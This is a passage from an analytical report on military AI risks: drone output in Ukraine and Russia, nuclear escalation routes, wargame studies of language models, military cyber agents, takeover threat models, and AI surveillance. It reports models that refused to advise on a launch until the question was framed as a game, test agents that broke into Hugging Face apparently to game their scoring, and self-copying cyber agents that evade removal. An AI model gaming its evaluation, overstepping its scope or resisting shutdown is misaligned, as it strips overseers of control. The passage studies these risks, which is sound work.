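That is roughly what has happened in Ukraine and Russia. Most of the growth has been in first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. In December 2025, Ukraine's defence minister expected the army to have received three million of them that year, nearly two and a half times as many as in 2024 (Zadorozhnyy, 2025, *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*).

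Estimates for 2026 are higher but vary widely. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* (2026) cites independent analysts who expected Ukraine to build five or six million drones, including naval ones. Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian serviceman and former member of parliament, put the figure for FPV drones alone at eight to nine million, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). His figure isn't official, but it fits the delivery data better than the analysts' estimate does. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that deliveries through the defense ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025.

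Russian output is even less certain. Syrskyi, citing military intelligence, said that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, while TechRadar reports a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year. Plans can exceed actual output, but the gap is still large. Nearly all these figures come from Ukraine, which was asking its allies for $60 billion in 2026 and had reasons to stress both its own capacity and the Russian threat.

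Even the lowest estimates are far above the figures Maas and colleagues had. At five million Ukrainian and 1.2 million Russian drones a year, it would take about four months to reach two million drones, enough for Aguirre's version of a million deaths. Reaching ten million, the number in the most demanding row of the table, would take about nineteen months at the lowest estimates and a little over seven at the highest.

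Long-range drones are a closer match for the attack drones in the Janes estimate. Syrskyi said in January 2026 that Russia was making more than 400 of these a day, according to UNN's *Russia overfulfilled state order for long-range drones, producing over 400 UAVs daily* (2026). At that rate, Russia would make as many in five days as Janes expected the whole world to buy in ten years. In October, Ukrainian intelligence put Russia's drone order for the year at over 100,000 and called it a bet on exhausting Ukraine's air defences, as Katola (2026) reports in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*.

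Production was therefore limited by peacetime demand, and that limit no longer supports the conclusion of Maas and colleagues. Yet the same war shows that Aguirre's arithmetic exaggerates how many people large numbers of drones can kill. At two drones per death, Ukraine's five million or more drones a year would kill at least 2.5 million people. At April's rate of losses, weapons of every kind would kill or badly wound about 420,000 Russian soldiers in a year. The comparison isn't exact, because soldiers are harder to kill than unprepared civilians and many drones attack vehicles and supplies. But it suggests that hitting people is now a bigger obstacle than making drones.

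Maas and colleagues also argued that states wanting to kill on this scale already have weapons for it, and this argument has held up better. An American B61 nuclear bomb costs an estimated $4.9 million, and North Korea's warheads perhaps $18 million to $53 million each. A government that owns such weapons would gain little from a $40 million swarm that might kill 100,000 people. A state without nuclear weapons might still want a swarm, because motors and cameras are much easier to buy than uranium or plutonium.

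Maas and colleagues also discuss drones that carry chemical or biological agents, or that attack nuclear power plants. Such attacks could kill far more people per drone, but the agent or the radiation would cause most of the deaths, and terrorists or armies could release either without drones.

### Most of these drones have pilots

Remote pilots fly most of these drones, so production figures are weak evidence of how widely autonomous weapons are used. VTC News reports that fully piloted drones remain the most numerous and cause most of the casualties. War Room (2025) attributes roughly 70 to 80% of battlefield casualties in the war to drones, but this estimate does not measure the casualties caused by autonomous weapons.

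Piloted drones don't meet Aguirre's definition, since someone has to fly each one. Russia's drone forces had 80,000 personnel in January 2026 and planned to have 165,500 by the end of the year, according to UNN. A country with millions of piloted drones still needs an army, whose members can tire, desert or refuse orders.

Ukraine's armed forces first bought AI-enhanced drones in 2024. They bought 10,000, equal to about 0.5% of the roughly two million drones of all kinds that the country produced that year. The share has probably grown since, but Salon notes that no reliable count exists and that drones with autonomous functions still seem to be a small part of the total.

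Most of those functions also leave the choice of target to a person. This includes the last-mile modules, which take over when jamming cuts the radio link. The CSIS report found that these modules raise hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. Fitting them to two million drones would cost at most $200 million. But one person still couldn't command all those drones, because someone would have to choose a target for each one.

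Weapons that choose their own targets are rarer, and people disagree about whether anyone has used them in Ukraine. According to The Decoder, CSIS found no fully autonomous systems on the battlefield there, but the reports about the V2U suggest otherwise. Mykhailo Fedorov, then recently Ukraine's defence minister, said in July 2026 that a Ukrainian drone with no radio link to a pilot had chosen its own targets in Crimea, but that Ukraine had not mass-produced it.

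A Russian strike in July 2026 falls between these categories. A small drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Its operators sent it to the station, and its software then chose the exact point to hit, most likely some propane tanks, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that investigators found an Nvidia computer with unencrypted object-recognition code in the wreckage. Katola's title overstates the drone's independence, since people had already chosen the petrol station.

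Some specialists expect operators to remain necessary for years. One told UNN, in *Without GPS and constant communication*, that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own might make an error on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians. That risk is a good reason for a careful army to keep people involved, but it would matter much less to an attacker who wanted to kill civilians.

Existing factories could therefore make enough drones to kill a million people, but no autonomous swarm on that scale exists. An attack would still need software that reliably finds people in ordinary surroundings, a way to launch millions of drones close to their victims, and a government willing to do it.

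### Killing a chosen group

A death toll may also be the wrong measure. Aguirre pointed out that autonomous weapons, unlike other weapons of mass destruction, can discriminate between people and leave buildings intact. A responsible army could use them to spare children and the wounded, but a government bent on murder could use them to select people by ethnicity, language or clothing, or by matching faces against photographs from the internet. Aguirre thought these abilities would make mass killing more likely, because they would ease the perpetrators' moral qualms and leave them usable territory.

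At Aguirre's prices, a government that wanted to destroy a minority of 300,000 people would need 600,000 drones and $120 million. The attack would wipe out a people, and perhaps its language, but it would not meet Maas and colleagues' threshold. The deaths would be less than a third of the number they require, and all would be in one country.

The mismatch is greater still for political killing. At the same rate, killing 5,000 judges, journalists, union leaders and opposition politicians would cost $2 million. The number of deaths would be tiny by the standards of this field, but the country would lose the people most able to resist its rulers, and everyone else would see that resistance could get them killed.

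In the 1994 Rwandan genocide, the killers used mostly machetes and small arms, but a very large number of people had to take part. Autonomous weapons could reduce the number of people needed, making it less likely that refusals would stop a genocide.

There is little evidence that current drones could accurately target people by ethnicity. The systems investigators have described recognise broad classes of object, such as trucks, people and fuel tanks. Telling one ethnic group from another through a small moving camera would be far harder, and the software would make many mistakes. But a murderous government might not care about the mistakes, and it could get names and addresses from its own records. Maas and colleagues list mass repression and genocide among the cases researchers have explored too little.

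### Applying the four tests

Maas and colleagues would count a million deaths across several regions as a global catastrophe. The war in Ukraine has made it harder to argue that industry could not produce enough autonomous weapons for an attack on that scale. Such an attack remains unlikely, because the attacker would need a new kind of swarm, access to many cities and a reason not to use existing weapons. Defining a catastrophe by its size also ranks the destruction of a small people below a flu epidemic that kills more.

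The answer is clearer if the test is permanence, because humanity could recover from a million deaths and the chance of extinction by drones is remote. At the highest estimates, Ukraine and Russia together would make about 16 million FPV drones in 2026. At that rate, building the ten billion drones in Turchin's model would take them about 600 years. Selective killing, like the permanent annexation of one country, would be a permanent loss but not an existential one.

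In a mass attack, drones would be the direct cause of the deaths rather than a risk factor. In a world war, which Turchin considers more likely, drones would be one of several contributors, and it would be hard to tell which deaths they had caused.

All these cases are ordinary risks if the test is who acts. An autonomous weapon selects its victim, but people decide whom it should look for and where to release it. The V2U needs no operator after launch, but it still does what the Russian army built it to do. This autonomy is different from loss of control, in which the drones would act against the wishes of the people who launched them.

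## Can military AI set off a nuclear war or a loss of control over AI?

Nuclear weapons can already kill far more people than any drone swarm that armies could soon build. According to Maas and colleagues, the American nuclear war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. They think military AI is more likely to contribute to a global catastrophe by raising the risk of nuclear war than through drone swarms.

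Researchers disagree about whether a nuclear war could be an existential catastrophe. The greatest danger to people far from the explosions is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. By one estimate, 100 nuclear bombs dropped on cities would cut American and Chinese maize and wheat production by 20 to 40% for five years and put up to two billion people at risk of starvation. Some scientists dispute the models behind such estimates. Other analyses suggest that humanity would survive even if more than 99.99% of people died, leaving fewer than 800,000. Critics reply that the survivors might die out later, or rebuild a society with much worse prospects.

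### Six routes to nuclear escalation

Maas and colleagues follow the scholar James Johnson in separating intentional escalation from three unintentional kinds. In intentional escalation, leaders knowingly strike because they expect to gain, for example by destroying the enemy's command first. In inadvertent escalation, they act on wrong information. In catalytic escalation, a third party provokes a war between two nuclear states by attacking their command systems. In accidental escalation, human and technical failures lead to a launch that nobody properly decided on.

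Much of the danger lies in nuclear command and control, meaning the satellites, radars, communication links and people that warn of an attack, carry out orders to fire and prevent unauthorised launches. Maas and colleagues describe six routes by which AI used within, around or against these systems could make escalation more likely.

The most direct way military AI could set off a nuclear war is if governments let it authorise launches, or compile target lists that nobody checks. The Soviet Union came close to this with Perimeter, a system from the late Cold War. Once someone had switched it on in a crisis, it could launch the country's arsenal almost automatically, with only a few human operators involved, if its sensors detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. Few governments seem to want anything similar now. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen,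 Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

That promise does not cover the other five routes, in which a human may still give the order. AI could speed up a conflict and leave leaders less time to decide. The belief that an enemy's AI is faster could also rush them, even if that AI doesn't work. AI could fail in systems that nuclear forces depend on, such as power grids, intelligence computers or the vehicles that carry warheads. Disinformation made with AI could mislead leaders, and a third party could spread it to start a war between its rivals.

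Hackers could also use AI to attack nuclear command systems. Even an attack on conventional forces is dangerous if those forces share equipment with nuclear ones, because the victim may think someone is disabling its nuclear weapons and may not quickly find out who. Finally, military AI could upset the nuclear balance, for example by helping one state track another's nuclear submarines, which might tempt either side to strike first. Drones sent only to watch nuclear forces could also make a state fear an attack, because they might look like scouts for one.

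The danger of each route varies by country. Britain's nuclear command systems support no conventional operations, so an attack on its ordinary forces is less likely to look like an attack on its deterrent. China has missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, which makes confusion easier. According to Maas and colleagues, the danger also depends on how quickly a country can launch, how old its equipment is, whether rivals are talking to each other, and luck.

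They give no probabilities for the six routes. Their best evidence is the Cold War record of false alarms and accidents in carefully designed systems. Adding automatic safeguards to such systems can make them more dangerous, because operators may no longer understand them or may trust them too much. But AI could also help, since better software might recognise a false alarm that an exhausted officer would believe. A list of possible routes isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

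### Does replacing soldiers make war easier to start?

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that sending machines into battle instead of soldiers makes it politically easier for a government to start a war, because fewer of its own people die. Between countries of similar strength, they expect more small clashes that could grow into larger wars. Against a weaker country, an aggressor would face less opposition from its own voters. The weaker side, unable to kill enemy soldiers on the battlefield, might turn to terrorism or assassination.

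They deliberately assume that the weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional armies do. Improving the technology makes the problem worse, because a better machine can replace more soldiers.

One reply is that fewer early deaths may calm a crisis. If two unmanned boats fire on each other in disputed waters, there are no grieving families for either government to answer to, and the public has less reason to demand revenge. Both governments can accept the loss of a boat while diplomats talk. This is plausible, and it concerns a later stage than the argument that machines make force politically easier to use. Machines could make clashes more frequent but each one less dangerous.

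Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute gives a reason to doubt that such clashes would stay small. An army wants to predict what its own weapons will do, but an enemy can exploit a predictable weapon. Each side therefore has an incentive to build weapons that improvise and react faster than people can intervene. A clash that had killed nobody could then escalate before either government decided to escalate it.

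### Aguirre's comparison of expected deaths

Aguirre also tried to compare the lives that autonomous weapons might save with the lives they might cost. Suppose a war between human armies would kill N soldiers, and a nuclear war would kill M people. Let p₁ be the probability that the war turns nuclear if humans fight it, and p₂ the probability if autonomous weapons replace them. The expected deaths are:

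Human soldiers: N + p₁M

Autonomous weapons: p₂M

The change from using autonomous weapons is the second line minus the first:

p₂M − (N + p₁M) = (p₂ − p₁)M − N

His essay instead gives the difference as (p₂ − p₁)(M − N). That is a slip. Since M is much larger than N, his expression is positive whenever p₂ is even slightly higher than p₁, so no number of soldiers' lives saved could ever justify the smallest added risk of nuclear war. In the correct version, autonomous weapons cost more lives than they save only if the probability rises by more than N/M. With 50,000 soldiers' deaths and four billion deaths in a nuclear war, the break-even rise is:

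50,000 ÷ 4,000,000,000 = 0.0000125 = 0.00125 percentage points

That is one chance in 80,000, so the slip makes almost no difference to Aguirre's conclusion. If autonomous weapons raised the probability of nuclear war by one percentage point, either formula would give an expected loss of just under 40 million lives.

His figures for N and M are rough. He assumed a nuclear war would kill one to seven billion people in its first year and a conventional war tens of thousands of soldiers at most. Losses in Ukraine suggest the second figure is too low, but even if a million soldiers died, the break-even rise would be only 0.025 percentage points.

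The result therefore depends almost entirely on p₁ and p₂, which someone has to estimate before using the formula. No all-out nuclear war has happened, so nobody can compare crises with and without autonomous weapons and measure a difference of one in 80,000. Aguirre cites estimates of between 0.5% and 20% for the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades. The gap between those estimates is more than 15,000 times the break-even rise.

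Whether autonomous weapons raise or lower the risk of nuclear war is also disputed. If they calmed crises, p₂ would be lower than p₁, and the same multiplication by four billion would make a huge case in their favour. The formula will convince anyone who already believes that these weapons raise the risk, but it is not evidence that they do.

It also assumes that the number of wars stays the same, while Simmons-Edler and colleagues are concerned that there would be more of them. Suppose that human armies would fight one war with a 0.2% chance of turning nuclear. If machines halved that chance for each war but led to three wars instead of one, the total chance would rise to about 0.3%, and expected deaths from nuclear war would rise from 8 million to about 12 million.

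### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments with language models provide some evidence on the narrower question of what advice such software might give in a crisis. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had models play invented nations in a wargame. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, most models escalated, some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use, and the escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That simulation included no nuclear options.

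The most elaborate recent study, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Then, without seeing the other's choice, each announced an intention and picked an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose action had changed.

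At least one side made nuclear threats or displays in every game. The table gives the share of games in which each model went further.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers three cases, one for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. In his main text, Payne attributes both GPT-5.2 cases to the accident rule, which turned already extreme choices into all-out war. But in three footnotes he describes all-out war as the model's own choice. If the main text is right, only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

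Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17% of its games without a deadline and all of its games with one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

The design limits what these rates can show about real governments, though they would be alarming as forecasts. Each percentage in the table comes from only 14 appearances by a model. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may have caused some of the change. The models were playing assigned characters, including a leader whom the briefing called unpredictable. One side also had to win the game, whereas real leaders can settle for a draw.

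Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and the company Scale AI used a simpler design. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and added sentences about threats to its survival. They gave each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight models five times, with the possible answers in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

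In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and the rate for nuclear use was below 2% for every model. The country being advised mattered more than the wording, with an average rate of 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The paper doesn't call this bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early, and an adviser might reasonably take that into account.

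The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% of them a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once might therefore receive a nuclear recommendation largely by chance. Consistency would not make the advice safe, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

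GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, with very different results. It recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers for Jensen and colleagues, yet used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games for Payne. Part of the explanation is that a game offers many chances to use them. If a model had a 2% chance of doing so in each turn, independently of the others, it would do so at least once in a 16-turn game about 28% of the time:

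1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28

The rest of the gap probably comes from the setting, since having to beat an opponent over many turns puts different pressures on a model than answering a single question does. Neither experiment shows that models have a fixed willingness to use nuclear weapons that would carry over to a real command post.

The language and framing of a prompt can change how a model responds to questions about nuclear strikes. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on a game in which two invented countries compete for a resource and only one has nuclear weapons. The models read the same history of nine rounds in different languages, then chose a level of pressure from 0 (pass) to 10 (launch). Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to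 answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. Refusals are therefore weak protection if a planner can get around them by calling the exercise a game.

None of these studies tested what officers do with a model's advice. Officers might ignore it or, when rushed, trust it too much. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with the models', and their multiple-choice format left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. The experiments are good evidence against relying on these models in a crisis, but they don't show how much the models would raise the chance of nuclear war.

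### Cyber agents that are hard to shut down

If an AI's bad advice led to a nuclear war, people would still have ordered the war, whereas in a loss of control nobody could stop or correct the AI. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, think the most likely military source of such a loss of control is software that plans and carries out cyberattacks on its own.

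They argue that physical weapons are unlikely to lead to a loss of control over AI. A robot that stops obeying still needs fuel, ammunition and repairs, so it can do only limited damage. Software needs none of these and can copy itself. If a cyber agent spread across computers in many countries, defenders would have to find every copy, and they might never be certain that they had.

Dubber and Lazar argue that two incentives make this worse. States want cyberweapons that threaten electricity, water and fuel supplies, because such threats are a powerful way to coerce an enemy, so an agent that escaped would already be good at attacking these essential services. Smaller countries might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys their government, as a cheap substitute for a nuclear deterrent. Such an agent, like Perimeter, could act on a false signal.

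Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent. AI tools could already help with most stages of a cyberattack, but they could not yet reliably decide on their own how to pursue a goal in an unfamiliar network. A large model split across distant computers would also run slowly.

Sceptics expect such an agent to break down quickly without human help. Dubber and Lazar reply that software can handle networks more easily than battlefields, because data travels in standard formats. WannaCry and NotPetya, two malicious programs that spread around the world in 2017, caused more than $14 billion in damage without any ability to adapt. Another objection is that defenders would notice large AI models copying themselves. Dubber and Lazar answer that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of company networks without being caught in time. They do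 not expect a treaty to prevent this, since code is easy to hide and spreads after a leak.

The 2017 attacks support Dubber and Lazar's claim that simple software can spread and do great damage, but they also show that people can recover from it. If nobody could fully remove an AI agent, people would have lost control of it, but whether that was an existential catastrophe would depend on what the agent prevented them from rebuilding. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing networks into separate parts, keeping manual controls for water and power, and storing records offline. If such measures worked, a society could live with a few surviving copies of the agent, as it does with other malicious software.

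AI agents have already gone beyond their assigned scope in a civilian setting. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The incident shows that agents can attack a real company without aiming to harm people, but not that they would be impossible to remove, since OpenAI moved to contain them once it found out.

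### Testing under pressure

Military competition could make failures like this more likely. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count race dynamics among the "risk amplifiers" that worsen every other danger from AI, because rivals feel pressure to deploy systems before testing them adequately. Dubber and Lazar expect the same pressure to lead states to deploy cyber agents without adequate testing. Maas and colleagues add that many armed forces lack clear safety standards for buying and developing AI.

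Armed forces also have reasons to be careful. A weapon that fails may kill troops on its own side, and an early accident can make commanders less enthusiastic about a new technology. That caution works best against faults that show up in exercises. But a system may behave well in every exercise and fail only in circumstances nobody could rehearse. For example, no one can test warning software against a real nuclear attack.

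Aguirre describes a further difficulty, which concerns obedience. A weapon that can refuse illegal orders, as soldiers can, is also able to disobey its commanders, perhaps mistakenly. But building weapons that always obey removes a barrier to atrocities. Stricter human control reduces the risk that a weapon will act on its own, but it leaves people free to misuse it.

### Would an AI takeover need armed robots?

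Critics object that armed robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI takeover. An AI trying to take power could hire mercenaries, break into computers or pay a laboratory to make a dangerous virus. And an army of robots can't seize a country unless a person or an AI directs it to. On this view, banning autonomous weapons would make one kind of AI failure less harmful without making AI easier to control.

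The objection is correct, but it doesn't show that military AI is harmless. A risk factor only has to make an outcome more likely. Smoking, for example, is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, but it still causes many cases.

Autonomous weapons could make an AI takeover easier by reducing the AI's dependence on people. Mercenaries and laboratory workers can become suspicious, refuse or call the police, but a drone under the AI's control cannot. An AI that could deceive almost anyone would gain little from such weapons, because it could already get people to act for it, but a less capable AI would gain more. The link between weapons and takeover is therefore strongest for AI that is dangerous but not overwhelmingly intelligent, which is also the kind that armies would be likely to have first.

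### Wars outside great-power rivalry

Most research on AI and catastrophic war concerns great powers. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving smaller states deserve more attention. They test the assumption that such wars pose much less catastrophic risk than great-power conflict against the alternative that the two risks are within a factor of ten of each other. Smaller wars are common, and researchers recorded 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their data begin in 1946.

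A small war could draw in great powers on opposite sides. Kempkey and colleagues describe this as a product of four terms:

Risk of great-power war = rate of smaller wars × share that great powers join × share that then escalate × (1 − share that leaders de-escalate)

AI could raise the risk through the last term even if it caused no new wars. Suppose leaders defuse 99% of dangerous escalations, and faster weapons and worse information reduce this to 98%. The last term rises from 0.01 to 0.02, so the risk of great-power war doubles. No proxy war led to a great-power war during the Cold War, which Kempkey and colleagues attribute partly to leaders having hours to decide and being able to talk to each other directly. They fear that AI will weaken those safeguards, though they accept that it might also improve crisis management.

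They also think smaller wars are likely to increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, because fighters learn skills in them that they can't get from a manual. Drug cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023. They note that human skill with drones, rather than knowledge of AI, has spread so far.

Their third hypothesis, that smaller wars raise the expected harm from loss of control, is the most speculative, and they don't try to put numbers on it. A government that is losing a war may deploy an AI system before anyone has made sure it can be controlled. If the war has killed or driven away its officials, it may let AI take over intelligence and planning, which gives a badly controlled system more information and power. In the confusion of war, with many AI systems and armed groups interacting, outsiders may not notice a failure or know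 whose system caused it.

All this assumes that smaller states and armed groups obtain AI capable enough to be hard to control, perhaps through openly released models. Even then, a desperate government may prefer a weapon it can rely on.

Kempkey and colleagues conclude that the evidence poorly supports the assumption of a large gap, at least for great-power war and terrorism. That goes further than their method allows, because they judge whether smaller wars raise or lower each risk, not by how much, and they do not estimate the risk from great-power conflict. Claiming that one risk is within a factor of ten of another requires estimates of both. They do establish that nobody has yet shown the gap to be large, so researchers who ignore smaller wars are relying on an untested assumption.

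## What kind of harm is AI surveillance by states?

Surveillance can do great harm without killing anyone, so death tolls, which help to classify drone swarms and nuclear wars, are of little use in classifying it. Governments have always spied on people, but AI has mainly reduced the labour this takes, so a state can closely watch a whole population instead of a few thousand suspects.

### How AI turns records into profiles

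Companies and governments hold records of where phones go, what people buy, who they write to and whose faces appear on camera. These records used to be hard to exploit in bulk because someone had to work out which ones concerned the same person. Software can now do much of this work. Matching programs link records that share an address, a device number or a pattern of movement. Image recognition turns video into a searchable list of faces and number plates, and language models translate and summarise messages.

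Suppose an analyst needs a working day to compile one profile. At 250 working days a year, profiling 100 million people in a year would take 400,000 analysts. If software compiles the profiles and selects 1% of them for analysts to spend a day reviewing each, 4,000 analysts are enough.

Much of the data that AI surveillance can draw on is for sale. According to CBS News, a panel that advised the US Director of National Intelligence listed data from social media, digital payments and apps for health, travel and navigation. The panel warned that buyers could use it to identify people who attend protests or take part in religious activities. In the past, an agency could have learned such things, if at all, only by targeting a particular person for a reason.

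The following profile is invented, but compiling it would require only these kinds of data. An agency buys a month of location records. One phone, identified only by a number, is at the same house at night and at a secondary school on weekdays. A marketing list shows two adults at that address, and a social media account shows that one of them, Anna, teaches chemistry. Payment data show donations to a housing charity, and data from a health app suggest that she has asthma. On Fridays her phone is at a mosque. One Saturday it is in a square where 3,000 people are protesting against evictions, and eleven other phones from that square have also been to her house. A language model summarises these records in a paragraph describing a Muslim chemistry teacher who probably organises protests. The inference about organising protests may be wrong, because the eleven visitors could be members of a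 choir she belongs to.

No single purchase in this example looks alarming. But the director's office (ODNI) accepted, in a statement reported by Defense One (2024), that data most people don't consider very sensitive can raise serious privacy concerns once agencies combine it and analyse it with better tools. ODNI (2024) also set stricter requirements for the kinds of purchased data that pose the greatest privacy risk. Agencies may find these hard to apply, because the panel had found that they did not know how much data they were collecting or what they were doing with it. *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* (Baumohl, 2023), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, describes this finding.

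### Harm to people, to public life and to elections

Anna has lost some privacy even if nobody acts on the profile. She may also come under suspicion for no good reason, which is common when states screen whole populations. Suppose 1,000 of the 100 million people are planning violence, and the software flags 90% of them but also 1% of everyone else. It then flags 900 plotters and about a million innocent people, so fewer than one in a thousand of the people flagged are plotters.

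Surveillance also harms public life. If Anna's colleagues hear that the police identified protesters by their phones, some will stay at home next time, and others will stop joining unions or criticising the government online. The greatest political harm is that people become less able to remove a government. Officials can stop a challenge before voters hear of it if they know whom the opposition is meeting, which judge has debts and which journalist has a source in the ministry.

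Each of these harms can occur without the others. An officer who secretly reads his former wife's messages invades her privacy without frightening the public. A row of fake cameras may keep people away from a square even though the cameras record nobody. A government that secretly monitors 500 judges, journalists, election officials and opposition candidates could become very hard to remove without anyone else noticing the surveillance.

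Human rights law covers all of these harms to some extent, since the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also protects the right to vote in genuine elections. Privacy is the easiest right to defend in court, because a named person can complain about a particular search. Someone who stayed at home out of fear often cannot show that anyone was watching. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and others who sued could not prove that the government was about to intercept their messages. Damage to elections is even harder to challenge in court, because it can build up from many searches that each look lawful, and the judges who would have to stop it may be among the targets.

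### Police, spies and soldiers

The rules also depend on who is watching and where. The strictest usually apply to police working inside their own country, because they can arrest the people they watch. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) describes the latest important case, *Chatrie*. After a robbery at a credit union in Virginia, police obtained a warrant that made Google identify phones within 150 metres of the building. Google's records located each phone to within about 20 metres every two minutes. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that police conduct a search when they demand such records, even for only two hours of movements.

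*Chatrie* was about data that police demanded, but an agency can also buy location data from a broker. Campaigners call this the data broker loophole. *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now*, by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, urges Congress to close it. Some limits on surveillance come from contracts with private companies. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, for example, bans spying on Americans, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic*.

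Foreign intelligence is under looser rules. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies require communications and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners believed to be abroad. A special court approves the programme once a year, and the agencies need no warrant for each target. One defence of the looser rules is that spies want warning of an attack, and may have to watch people who have committed no crime to get it. A better defence is that a government usually can't arrest the foreigners whose email it reads, and reading it doesn't keep that government in office. This second defence fails for exiles and for people under occupation.

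It also fails when agencies search the collected messages for their own citizens. Americans write to foreigners, so collection under Section 702 includes their messages too, and Congress has been debating whether officials should need a warrant to search for those messages. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection may continue until the court's yearly approval expires in March 2027.

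On the battlefield, soldiers need no warrant to watch an enemy. International humanitarian law gives them a reason to watch more, because a commander who has observed a building for two days can better tell whether a family still lives there. But mistakes can be fatal. Police might question someone who changes address often, one of the signs that Lavender reportedly counts, whereas in a war the same pattern could help put that person on a list for attack. An army that occupies a town for years also acts as its police force, so the case for loose wartime rules is much weaker and human rights law matters more.

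### Evidence from China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI surveillance suppresses dissent. They knew of essentially no systematic evidence on the question. They studied facial recognition in China between 2014 and 2020, using news reports of 9,267 episodes of protests, public demands and threats, and 28,023 contracts between AI firms and public security agencies. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

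When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes the technology's effect hard to measure, because police buy most of it where people are already restless.

Beraja and colleagues got round the problem with the weather, which can change how many people turn out but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. They used 18 weather measurements, and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, to predict when unrest was likely. Then they asked whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. With every quantity in standard deviations, their basic estimate is:

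Effect of protest-prone weather on unrest = 0.918 − 0.227 × police AI stock

The effect is 0.918 when the stock is average (zero on this scale). It is 0.691, about a quarter lower, when the stock is one standard deviation above average.

| What the local government had bought more of | Change in the effect of the weather |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition for the police | About a quarter lower |
| Facial recognition and cameras together | Lower by half or more |
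| Cameras alone | No effective reduction |
| AI for banks, hospitals, schools and other public bodies | No significant change |

The null results in the last two rows support the main finding. If well-run prefectures simply bought more technology and also had fewer protests, AI for hospitals should have appeared to reduce protests too. Local leaders' hopes of promotion and earlier unrest did not explain the pattern either.

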